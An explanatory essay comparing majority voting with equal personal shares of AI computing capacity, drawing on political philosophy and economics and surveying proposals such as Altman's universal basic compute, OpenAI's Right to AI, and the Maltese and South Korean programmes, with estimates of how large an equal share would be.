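# Equal personal shares of AI capability as an alternative to voting on AI

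## Voting on one decision and dividing control into shares

There are two ways to give people equal control over AI. They can vote together on one decision that binds them all, or each person can receive an equal share of AI capability to direct without anyone else's consent. Universal basic compute, one proposal for equal shares, would give everyone an equal allotment of the processing capacity that AI runs on.

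If ten people share 1,000 hours of AI computing time, six may want to spend it on medical research and four on teaching tools. If they decide by majority vote, all 1,000 hours go to medical research. If they divide the time equally, each person gets 100 hours, so 600 hours go to medical research and 400 to teaching tools. Both methods treat the ten people equally, but only dividing the time gives the minority any hours for teaching tools.

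The contrast depends partly on what the ten people vote on. They could also vote on a proposal to split the time 600 to 400, which might pass. But to get a majority of six, the four would need votes from at least two of the people who want medicine, whereas under the division they don't need anyone else's support.

### What there is to divide

An AI model is a computer program that developers train by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program's output fits a large body of examples. Inference means running the finished model to do work such as answering a question or writing software. Both training and inference need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, and an hour in the example means an hour of one such chip's time. Companies usually measure the use of language models in tokens, units of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. A personal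 agent is an AI system that acts, negotiates and buys on behalf of one person.

A share could therefore take the form of chip time, a number of tokens or the services of an agent. Inference is easy to divide into shares because a person with 100 hours of chip time can run a finished model for 100 hours, whatever other people do with theirs. Training is harder to divide because ten people who each train a model on 100 hours end up with ten small models, and none of them has the larger model they could have built with their combined 1,000 hours.

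### Impact and influence

"Equal control" can mean more than one thing. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), distinguished two kinds of political power, impact and influence. Impact is the difference a person can make alone, by voting for or choosing one decision over another. Influence also includes the difference they can make by leading or persuading others to believe, vote or choose as they do.

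Dworkin also asked whose power to compare. A horizontal comparison is between private citizens, and a vertical comparison is between a citizen and an official. Horizontal equality alone is a poor test of democracy, because the subjects of a dictatorship are equal in having no political power, and one-party states usually give each citizen one vote for the party. Vertical equality of impact is impossible wherever people elect representatives. No reform short of abolishing Congress would give every American voter the same power over national affairs as a junior congressman. Vertical equality of influence is at least conceivable. If senators always voted as most of their constituents wished, and voters could easily remove those who did not, a senator's own opinion would affect the outcome no more than any constituent's.

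One vote each gives the ten voters equal impact, because no ballot weighs more than another. This is true even in a large election, where, as Li points out in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, a single ballot is very unlikely to decide anything. Influence remains unequal. In one of Dworkin's examples, a censor silences one citizen and lets another speak. In the other, a rich man controls a newspaper while a poor man cannot afford a copy. The two people in each example still have one vote each. The same can happen among the ten voters. Suppose one of the four who want teaching tools is a gifted speaker and wins over two of the other six. Teaching now has six votes and gets all 1,000 hours because of her, although her own ballot counted no more than anyone else's.

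Dworkin defined impact and influence for politics, but the terms also apply to divided control. A person's impact is then whatever they can bring about with their own 100 hours, and their influence adds what they can bring about through other people's hours. Each convert moves 100 hours, so if the same speaker wins over the same two people, 200 hours move to teaching and the other 800 stay where they were. Under a majority vote, her first convert produces a tie, her second moves all 1,000 hours, and a third would change nothing. Dividing the hours limits what she gains from any one convert, but she still has more influence than a person who persuades nobody. AI adds a complication, because a holder could also use their share to gain influence, by spending all 100 hours on composing arguments tailored to each of the other nine people.

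The vertical comparison also applies when control is divided into shares, with share holder and supplier in place of voter and official. The ten people in the example have no official above them, but in practice somebody owns the chips and sets the terms on which others use them.

### Whether influence should be equal

Dworkin thought that political influence need not be equal. He offered two explanations for why many people object to the political influence of a Rockefeller. They may think any large inequality of influence is wrong in itself, or they may think nobody should be that rich and the influence is a particularly bad consequence of the unjust wealth. To choose between these explanations, Dworkin imagined a society that had divided wealth fairly. Some people there would still have more influence than others because they had spent more of their equal wealth on campaigns, studied more,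 or lived in a way that made others trust them. He saw no need to correct this. He thought that people who guard against having too much influence, or resent having too little, treat political power as "a discrete resource rather than a collective responsibility" and stop asking which policy is right.

In his later book *Sovereign Virtue*, as Li summarises it, Dworkin added that limits on campaign spending can treat people unequally, because they stop people who care about politics from using their fair share on what matters to them while leaving everyone else free to do so. By that reasoning, someone who spent all 100 hours persuading the other nine would do nothing objectionable, provided the original division was fair.

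In *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, Daniel Wodak (2024) argues that political equality means equal influence, a view Dworkin rejected. His main evidence is Australian electoral law. Australia requires its citizens to enrol and vote, and fines those who do not. In 1962 it gave all Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults the right to vote in federal elections but exempted them from the duty to enrol until 1983. Overall turnout in that period was about 95 percent. Accurate figures for the exempted citizens are scarce, but many accounts put their participation significantly lower. Wodak argues that the exemption took away none of their opportunities and, if anything, gave them the extra option of staying at home without a fine. Yet the law made them less equal as citizens, and he thinks the natural explanation is that it reduced their actual influence. He concludes that political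 equality requires equal influence because the state must treat citizens as equal coauthors of the law, and they are equal coauthors only if they all in fact take part.

Dworkin had objected that equal influence would require holding back charismatic or highly motivated people. Wodak replies that the duty to equalize influence falls on the state, which must respect free speech. The state may make voting compulsory, and perhaps regulate campaign money, but it may not silence a popular podcaster to make influence more equal. He is less sure how equal influence fits with electing representatives, who have more influence than their voters, and he says at the end that he does not know whether his view is true.

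The Australian case is still relevant because an equal allotment can hide unequal effects. If three of the ten never use their computing time, all ten have had the same opportunity, but only seven have had any effect. Wodak's argument does not settle whether that is unfair, because it concerns authorship of the law and applies to privately directed hours only where their use affects common decisions.

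Peter Josse takes a third position in *Dworkin and Political Equality*, arguing that political equality requires only equal impact, and that equal impact is desirable between citizens and officials as well as among citizens. Equal shares look promising by that standard, at least if officials and suppliers hold no more than anyone else.

Dworkin's theory of justice starts from an imagined auction in which everyone bids for resources with equal means. According to Li, Dworkin held that once a society has divided its resources justly, equality gives its citizens no further claim to equal political power, and one person, one vote is worth keeping mainly because people have come to see it as a declaration of equal standing. Li objects that citizens can demand a moral justification for how the voting system distributes power, because votes produce laws that the state enforces by coercion. On this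 view, a widely shared feeling about what the vote symbolises is not enough. If Li is right, people have a claim to an equal say over binding rules that no amount of computing time can replace. Even if Dworkin is right, his argument assumes a fair division of all resources, and equal computing time for people with very unequal incomes is far from that.

### Voting compared with buying

Economists compared collective and separate choice long before anyone proposed sharing out compute. The fullest early comparison is an article by the American economist James Buchanan (1954), available in French as *Vote et marché*. Buchanan examined the individual act of choosing rather than which method serves society better. He assumed that people know equally well what each option would bring, and listed six differences between a voter and a buyer. Those concerning certainty, responsibility and outvoted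 minorities matter most for equal shares.

Buyers know the direct result of a choice because they get what they choose. Voters who could foresee every consequence of every possible outcome would still not know which outcome to expect, because that depends on how other people vote. Buchanan thought this uncertainty may lead people not to vote for the option they like best. In the example, a person who puts 100 hours into teaching tools knows that 100 hours will go to teaching tools. Dividing control offers no more certainty than voting about whether the tools will be any good.

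Buchanan later qualified the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of the book he wrote with Gordon Tullock. They observed that groups vote repeatedly, so a voter can promise support on a later question in return for support on this one. Where people reach such bargains, the uncertainty disappears. If the ten people allocate 1,000 hours every month, the four can offer the six their support in a later month in return for support now.

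On responsibility, Buchanan argued that a buyer has to make a choice and bears its consequences, whereas a voter can stay at home and the group will decide anyway. Buyers therefore tend to weigh the alternatives more carefully. In the later chapter, the reason buyers cannot abstain is that a consumer who stays out of the market will starve. That reason does not apply well to computing time. Nobody starves by leaving 100 hours unused, so a holder can neglect a share much as a citizen can neglect a vote. But a holder still bears the consequences of a careless choice, since hours spent on one project are gone for every other.

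The two methods differ most in how they treat minorities. A voter on the losing side has to accept a result they voted against, which Buchanan called coercion. Nobody overrules a buyer this way. The options in a vote also usually exclude one another, while a buyer can take a little more of one thing and a little less of another. The 1,000-to-nothing and 600-to-400 results show both differences.

The last item on Buchanan's list is power. Buyers usually have unequal amounts of money, while voters, at least ideally, have one vote each. Buchanan maintained that the other five differences would remain even if everyone had the same earning power. He also wrote that voting loses this apparent advantage if a society can change the distribution of power in the market separately. This is close to the case for equal shares, which would keep the buyer's certainty and freedom but remove the inequality.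 But Buchanan held that people must vote on whether and how far to redistribute, and on which matters to leave to individual choice. The ten people would therefore need to make some collective decision before anyone could have 100 hours.

He also saw advantages in voting that admirers of markets often leave out. People who vote know that they are choosing for a group, and they may apply different values than when they choose for themselves. A man can vote for prohibition and still visit his bootlegger without feeling inconsistent. Voters also compare situations in which everyone is bound by the same rule. A businessman who would put up a billboard in an unregulated town might vote to ban all billboards, including his own, because he prefers a town without any, which he can't choose when each business decides separately.

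The economist Milton Friedman made the argument about minorities with a simpler example in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2012) reproduces, he calls the market "a system of proportional representation", in which each man can have the colour of tie he wants without having to find out what the majority wants and submit to it. Political decisions tend to require conformity, and Friedman thought a great advantage of markets was that they reduce the number of questions people must settle politically.

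Ties are an easy case because Friedman's shopper can afford one and the choice doesn't harm anyone else. A market represents people in proportion to what they can spend, and only an equal division, like the one among the ten, makes it represent them in proportion to their number. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock used the similar example of a person choosing to wear red underwear, which presumably harms nobody else, to illustrate an activity suited to purely private decision. The example doesn't show how many activities are like it. Buchanan had already conceded in a footnote to the 1954 article that when buyers' choices affect others, buyers don't take the full social cost into account. A person who used 100 hours of computing time to send fraudulent messages would be making such a choice.

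A tie is no worse for its buyer if the next customer chooses a different colour. Buchanan recognised that many goods do depend on other buyers, because they stop being made if too few people buy them. He treated this as a secondary matter, since the buyer still got what was on sale at the time. With AI it may be the main one. Suppose ten people have equal shares of 1,000 hours of AI time, and six of them want a medical project that needs 700 hours to produce any result. If the group votes, the project gets all 1,000 hours and succeeds. If each person controls a share, the project gets 600 hours and produces nothing, although all six directed their shares exactly as they wished.

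How well equal shares can replace a vote therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether they give people equal impact. Holders differ in what they can do with 100 hours, they may be free to sell those hours, and companies and governments control far more. The second is what problems arise when each person decides without coordinating with others. Their choices may harm people who had no part in them, and some projects are too large for any one share.

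## What the proposals would give each person

Few people who propose giving everyone a share of AI have said exactly what a share would contain. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked about dividing computing capacity or tokens. OpenAI's policy papers and several governments' programmes instead concern the right to use a finished model. Other proposals would give each person an AI agent. The differences matter because a person could sell a stock of tokens but probably not a subscription, and the value of a subscription depends on how strong the model is.

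### Compute and tokens

In May 2024 the hosts of All-In, a technology and business podcast, asked Altman about a study he had backed of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. According to TechSpot, the study gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. Altman said he had begun thinking about the subject in 2016, and that AI's development since then made him wonder whether something else would work better. In Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he suggests "universal basic compute", under which everybody would get "a slice of GPT 7's compute". GPT-7 did not yet exist; the models they discussed were from the GPT-4 generation. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to someone doing cancer research. He said they would own a "productivity slice" rather than dollars.

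Altman didn't say how large a slice would be, how often people would get a new one, who would supply it, or whether "everybody" meant Americans or the whole world, and the hosts didn't ask. "GPT-7's compute" could mean the compute used to train the model or the compute used to run it (inference). He probably meant inference, because nobody can use or resell part of a training run that has already finished.

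Altman returned to the idea in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He worried that AI could upset "the balance of power between capital and labor", and wrote that OpenAI was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He also offered an alternative, making AI as cheap as possible. He estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every 12 months. Lower prices would let a poor person use far more AI than before, but they wouldn't divide it equally, because someone with a thousand times as much money could still buy a thousand times as many tokens.

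Altman first put numbers on a share in July 2025, in episode *#599* of This Past Weekend, the comedian Theo Von's podcast. Von asked how people would survive financially if a few companies owned the AI. Altman guessed at two outcomes. In one, everyone gets a model as good as GPT-7 for free and grows richer by using it, so it doesn't matter who owns the cluster, the many chips that run the model. In the other, most of the value comes from things the AI systems discover, such as cures and new kinds of energy, and that value goes to the owners of the clusters. Society would then need some way to share it.

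As one way to do so, he imagined a world that generates 20 quintillion tokens a year, a quintillion being a billion billion. The ordinary market would get 12 quintillion, and the world's eight billion people would divide the other 8 quintillion equally. Altman said this would give everyone a trillion tokens. In fact it would give them a billion:

8 × 10¹⁸ tokens ÷ 8 × 10⁹ people = 10⁹ tokens per person

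Giving everyone a trillion tokens would take 8 × 10²¹ tokens, 400 times what Altman imagined the whole world producing. He had said he was making the numbers up, so the error doesn't damage the idea, but anyone who repeats his figure overstates the size of a share a thousandfold. His proposal would divide only 40 percent of the tokens equally. The other 60 percent would go to whoever could pay, including people who had already received their equal share of a billion tokens.

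People could sell their tokens, or pool them for something like an art project. Altman preferred this to a monthly cheque because he thought people needed agency and wanted to feel they had "a voice in governing the future". Tokens would let people decide how to use their own share, but would give them no say in which model a company trains next or how buyers use the market's 12 quintillion tokens. For that, people would need something closer to a vote. Altman called the proposal crazy and possibly bad, and said someone should think about it more.

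By 2026 Altman had become even less supportive of cash payments. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the change to an interview on 30 April with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as now proposing "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, a report from May, describes this as support for universal basic compute. But his words leave open whether people would own computing capacity or shares in companies, and owning shares would not give a person any AI to direct.

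### The right to use a model

OpenAI as a company has proposed a right of access to AI without specifying how much each person would get. Lehane (2025) set out the idea in *To get AI right, it should be a right* in August 2025, when he was the company's head of policy. He compared AI with electricity and clean water, and argued that nobody should be locked out of modern life because they can't afford it. He reasoned that railways, electricity and the internet brought great progress but also left deep inequalities, which governments considered only after the technology had spread. The "Right to AI" would cover useful, free tools, but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". Under the proposal, people would also be able to switch providers and take their data and preferences with them. Lehane added that most of OpenAI's users were already on free plans, so by his account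 the company was already providing part of the right.

In April 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea in a 13-page paper on industrial policy. Its announcement page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), called the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes, in one line, treating access as essential infrastructure, with training and affordable, widespread availability. The paper is more definite about quality. In a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI wrote that taking part in an economy built on AI "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". It said people need AI that is useful and affordable, protects their privacy and expands their agency. OpenAI did not go further for safety reasons, because some systems may need controls as they become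 more capable.

This would set a minimum rather than divide capability equally. OpenAI could keep its promise to both a person who had only the guaranteed model and a company that had a much stronger one. How much the difference between the models matters depends on the task. The guaranteed model might work well for writing a letter to a landlord but do badly in a negotiation if the landlord had the stronger one.

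How the right would work in practice is still an open question, even for OpenAI. In August 2026 the company announced grants to 14 outside projects, listed in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One of them, at the European Centre for International Political Economy, will develop "a practical framework" for the Right to AI and compare ownership models such as employee ownership and social wealth funds. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027.

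Malta has started giving out AI subscriptions. On 16 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with the Maltese government to give all citizens a free year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of its chatbot, after they complete an AI course that the University of Malta developed. Thian reports in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* that residents aged 14 and above qualify and register with their national digital identity. The course takes about two hours online, in Maltese or English, and those who finish can choose Microsoft 365 Copilot instead. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public body, distributes the subscriptions, and the government plans to include more citizens who live abroad.

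More than 29,000 people had registered and started within seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). The responsible minister, Silvio Schembri, said that about 32,000 have since completed the course, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. That is a quick start for a country of a little over half a million people, but the great majority do not yet have the subscription that the announcement promised to all citizens. The figure also doesn't show how many of the people who finished the course use the subscription.

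In July 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, urged people to take up free AI subscriptions. Only 100,000 are available, all for people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026), so most Malaysians of that age will not get one.

In December 2025 the science minister of South Korea, a country of 51 million people, told the president that giving everyone unrestricted access to AI would cost too much. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, proposed starting with university students and vulnerable groups (The Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*). Seven months later the government promised to launch a free chatbot service called "AI for All" within the year (The Express Tribune, *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year*, 2026).

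The ministry then chose three groups of companies from six applicants. Their leaders are the telecoms operators SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao. Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, reports that the groups will receive 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips this year and government help with the cost of the service later. The 512 chips amount to about one for every 100,000 people, so the companies will presumably have to run much of the service on their own chips.

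The services will launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) describes each group's plans. Kakao will put its agent inside the KakaoTalk messenger, where it can search, make reservations and pay within one conversation. The company wants 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million by the end of 2027. KT will combine a general agent with services for education, finance, shopping and dealing with the government. People who have trouble with apps will be able to reach SK Telecom's agent by phone call or text.

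South Korea has about 23 million users of generative AI, and only about 2 million of them pay for it, according to Edaily. The government says it is funding the scheme so that the rest can use high-performance AI without a financial burden, and so that the public keeps its access if foreign companies raise their fees or restrict use. It also wants to build up a domestic industry. Operators must send at least half of all queries to their own Korean models and a further 30 percent to models from other Korean companies, according to PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility*. The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* calls this rule "a sovereign AI play disguised as a public service" because it guarantees Korean developers a market. Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* also treats the scheme as industrial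 policy, and as Seoul's most ambitious bet of that kind in a generation. Under the rule, users of the free service will mostly get Korean models, whether or not foreign ones are better.

### An agent for each person

South Korea's plan also extends beyond access to a model to personal agents. One agent will fill in applications for public programmes on people's behalf, and the ministry intends to move towards one agent per citizen from 2027. Two earlier proposals started with the idea of a personal agent.

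In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a short statement about "personal superintelligence", by which he meant an AI system far more capable than a human that would help its user pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta aimed to bring this to everyone. He contrasted it with a future in which centrally directed superintelligence automates all valuable work and people live on a dole from its output. This resembles the contrast between separate shares and common decisions, but Zuckerberg was describing a product and did not offer anyone an entitlement to it. He didn't give a price or say whether everyone's system would be equally capable.

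Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* comes closer to proposing an entitlement. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that bargains for them with other people's agents over matters such as noise and traffic. Anyone without an agent would be at a serious disadvantage, so he suggests that governments or philanthropists pay for basic agents, much as states pay for public defenders. He mentions a "right to an agent" but doesn't define it.

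Krier describes two ways to provide the support. In the first, the state gives out "agent vouchers", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, which let families choose among competing schools. The vouchers would be generous for democratic decisions, healthcare choices and educational planning, but would not cover disputes about garage parking or lawn ornaments. He acknowledges that somebody would have to decide centrally which uses are essential, even though his essay argues against central planners. The second avoids this problem by giving everyone a base allocation of compute credits to spend as they like. Krier thinks a mixture might work best, with a universal allocation for personal use and extra support wherever a constitution guarantees equal participation.

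Krier's base allocation fits the idea of an equal share better than his vouchers do, because its holder decides how to use it. He doesn't say how large it would be, or whether people could sell their credits or add to them with their own money. At one point he writes of "underwriting entry-level agents for the poorest citizens", which would be a form of welfare rather than an equal share for everyone.

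He expects the cost of agents to approach zero and points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a billionaire could gain a great deal by running a thousand agents but almost nothing by buying a thousand phones.

A holder's control over an agent would be limited. Krier's agents would obey the law first, then their provider's terms, and the user's wishes only within those bounds. A user whose agent refuses to discuss certain topics could switch to another provider. Krier thinks competition will make this remedy effective because he expects switching costs to be close to zero.

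### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What each person gets | Can they sell it? | How long it lasts | Who supplies it | Is the quality equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2024 | A slice of GPT-7's compute | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if everyone uses the same model |
| Altman, February 2025 | A "compute budget" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman, July 2025 | A billion tokens, by his figures | Yes | A new share each year | Not stated | Not stated |
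| OpenAI's Right to AI | Use of affordable AI tools | Not stated | No end date | AI companies, perhaps with public subsidy | No, only a minimum |
| Malta | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot | No provision for it | One year | OpenAI or Microsoft | Yes, among people who choose the same product |
| South Korea | Chatbots and agents | No provision for it | No end date announced | Groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao | Differs between the three groups |
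| Meta | A "personal superintelligence" | Not stated | Not stated | Meta | Not stated |
| Krier's vouchers | Credits for an agent in essential matters | Not stated | Not stated | Competing companies | Depends on the company chosen |
| Krier's base allocation | Compute credits for any purpose | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Equal credits, but agents may differ |

Most of the missing details are in proposals that nobody has tried to carry out. Malta and South Korea had to decide who would supply the service and who would receive it. Altman had no programme to run, so he could leave those details out.

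A right to use a model also doesn't guarantee each person an equal share. Suppose the ten people with 1,000 hours of computing time let everyone in the group use the chips freely. If one person uses 400 hours, the other nine have 600 between them. A cap of 100 hours each would come closer to an equal share, but unused hours would go back to the supplier. Holders couldn't give them to someone else, as they could with Altman's tokens.

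### Shares of income and shares of capability

Cash payments and public wealth funds can also spread the gains from AI equally, but they share out income without changing who holds the capability. Someone who receives a cheque would have to buy AI before they could direct any, and may well need the money for rent.

OpenAI's April 2026 paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund separately from the Right to AI. As Gardels describes it, the fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt the technology, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The payments would rise when AI companies did well, but the companies' managers would still decide how the chips were used.

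The distinction between a share of AI capability and a cash payment doesn't hold in several cases, including resale. Altman thinks a regular cheque isn't enough for people, but anyone who sold all their tokens every year would in effect be getting a regular cheque.

The comparison also depends on how prices change. Suppose AI costs $1 per million tokens, and one person gets $100 a year while another gets 100 million tokens, so both can use the same amount at first. If the price falls tenfold, the cash buys a billion tokens, while the 100 million tokens are worth only $10. If the price rises tenfold, the cash buys only 10 million tokens, and the 100 million tokens are worth $1,000. A fixed number of tokens therefore protects people against rising prices, which is one of the South Korean government's worries, but gives them less than cash would if prices fall as fast as Altman estimated. He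 didn't say whether his shares would be a fixed number. If people always split 40 percent of the world's tokens, their shares would grow along with production.

Ownership of companies is a harder case, because shares usually carry votes. Gardels mentions an earlier proposal by Altman to tax companies above a certain valuation at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, which they would pay in shares to a fund. If the companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, it would own a little over a fifth of each company after ten years. An owner of that size could influence what AI companies do. But citizens could use this influence only jointly, through the fund's managers or by voting among themselves, so the fund would bring back the collective decision that equal shares are meant to avoid.

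### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI sells AI, so it would benefit if governments bought AI for everyone, as its critics have stressed. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that the section on the Right to AI begins with schools, libraries and underserved communities, then turns to building energy infrastructure faster, with subsidies and investment credits. He concludes that governments would pay for OpenAI's expansion. He similarly objects to the Public Wealth Fund because it would tie social programmes to the success of the AI industry.

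Salvaggio's most telling example is a California bill, SB 1047. Besides safety rules for AI developers, it provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Salvaggio acknowledges that the company may have disliked the details or thought states shouldn't regulate AI. Still, CalCompute would have given people computing power from a public supplier, whereas OpenAI's programme in Malta gives them access to the company's own product.

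Specialists in AI policy were more divided about the April paper. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out", but didn't think this was a reason to dismiss the paper. She agreed that governments were behind. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, said she had heard nearly all of the paper's ideas in the Senate's discussions in 2023 and 2024, and that there was no mechanism for carrying them out.

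Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper improved on vaguer predecessors. He also pointed out that OpenAI executives were backing a political group that attacks politicians who support some of the same policies. The harshest critic, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that ideas this large need years of political work, and that publishing them without that work was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

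Axios describes Altman's interest in universal basic compute as one of several efforts by billionaires to prevent a populist revolt against their wealth. That may be right, but a proposal that serves its author's interests can still be good. Motives are more useful for deciding which details to check than for judging the proposal itself.

Weeks warns that compute credits could replace democratic citizenship with "corporate dependency". People can spend cash anywhere, but they can spend compute credits only with companies that have compute. Governments would reduce this danger if they enforced Lehane's own conditions, that people should be able to change providers and take their data with them. Malta's subscriptions last a year. Unless the government renews the offer, people who have come to rely on them will then have to pay or stop using them. George Osborne, OpenAI's head of country partnerships,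 said the initiative would "speed AI adoption". Malta has not made public what it gave in return. Illum reports that the government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI because the contents are commercially sensitive, though the minister has offered to show it to an opposition member of parliament in confidence.

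## How much one share amounts to

Only Altman put a number on a share, and he made it up. Estimates of how many AI chips exist give a better idea of what each person would get.

### A few minutes a day on one chip

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is one chip for every 400 people. If all eight billion people took equal turns, each would get:

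24 hours × 20 million chips ÷ 8 billion people = 0.06 hours, or 3.6 minutes a day

Chips differ greatly in power, so Epoch AI also converts the total into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. One share is then about 2.7 minutes of H100 time a day, or 16 hours a year. Both results are rough, because most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the totals include some chips that their owners have retired or not yet installed.

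The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, 2026) found that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that rate held until the end of 2026, a share would now equal about nine minutes a day on the chips of late 2025.

All these figures assume that the chips do nothing else. Companies, hospitals and governments would have no chips to use, and nobody could train a new model. Under Altman's split, which left 60 percent to the market, the 3.6 minutes would shrink to about 1.4 minutes.

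### What a share can do

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the company's newest at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, which in May 2026 was the most capable model that anyone could download. The estimate depends heavily on how much text the model takes in before it answers. The chips store data about every token of a request and reread it each time they produce a new token, so long requests take much more of their time.

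Dividing Epoch AI's totals by eight billion people gives these shares, with an answer counted as 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words:

| Text the model takes in per request | World output per second | One person's share per day | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens | 216,000 tokens | 216 |
| 25,000 tokens (a typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens | 65,000 tokens | 65 |
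| 128,000 tokens (a long job for an agent) | 500 million tokens | 5,400 tokens | 5 |

For ordinary questions, an equal share is more than most people could use. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need almost 11 hours to read 216 answers. But five answers a day is very little for an agent that works through long documents or large programs, because one job can take dozens of steps. The Blackwell chips make up only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the real shares would be larger, perhaps two and a half times as large if the other chips do this work equally well.

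Stronger models cost more to run. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on Epoch AI's index of capabilities as OpenAI's GPT-5 did in August 2025, and the best models have improved since then. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027, where an agent is one continuous session of a model. The estimate for the most capable models is 30 to 170 million agents, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, is 1.9 billion. If everyone in the world had an equal share of those chips, each person could run one of the strongest agents for 5 to 31 minutes a day, or the cheaper one for nearly six hours.

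### Altman's trillion tokens

Altman's figure of a trillion tokens per person covered one year, because he was dividing up a year's output. In June 2026 he said that the heaviest user inside OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. That is about 1.2 trillion a year, so a trillion tokens each would have let everyone on Earth use AI almost as heavily as that person. The billion tokens that his numbers actually yield would last that user about seven hours.

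His imagined world also produces far more tokens than the real one. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that all AI providers process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 160 quadrillion a year. The estimate probably includes both the text that models take in and the text they write.

| | Tokens per year, worldwide | Compared with current output | Tokens per person |
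|---|---|---|---|
| Current output, divided equally | 160 quadrillion | 1 | 20 million |
| Altman's imagined world, with 40 percent divided | 20 quintillion | 125 times | 1 billion |
| Enough for a trillion tokens each | 8 sextillion | 50,000 times | 1 trillion |

If an equal share is 20 million tokens per person, OpenAI's heaviest user consumes the equivalent of 60,000 shares. Ordinary employees of technology companies also use far more than an equal share. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to around a million output tokens per employee per day. For requests of the same length, an equal share of the Blackwell chips is 65,000 output tokens per day.

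Altman's figure of 20 quintillion tokens could plausibly be reached within a few years, though it would take a 125-fold increase in the number that providers process. That number has been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate the increase would take a little over two years. Supply may not keep up, however. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of a fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate the increase would take four years. Providers could get there sooner by using smaller models, but a token from a small model is usually worth less.

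### Models can be copied, computing time can't

A finished model is a file. Kimi K2.6 consists of a trillion numbers that take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Giving one more person a copy takes nothing away from those who already have one, so all eight billion people could have the whole model as long as its owner allowed it. Computing time would have to be divided equally, because an hour that one person uses is unavailable to everyone else.

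Owners don't usually give that permission for their best models. The models that anyone can download are 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On this measure, if everyone had a copy of the best downloadable model, they would be only about half a year behind what closed models can do now.

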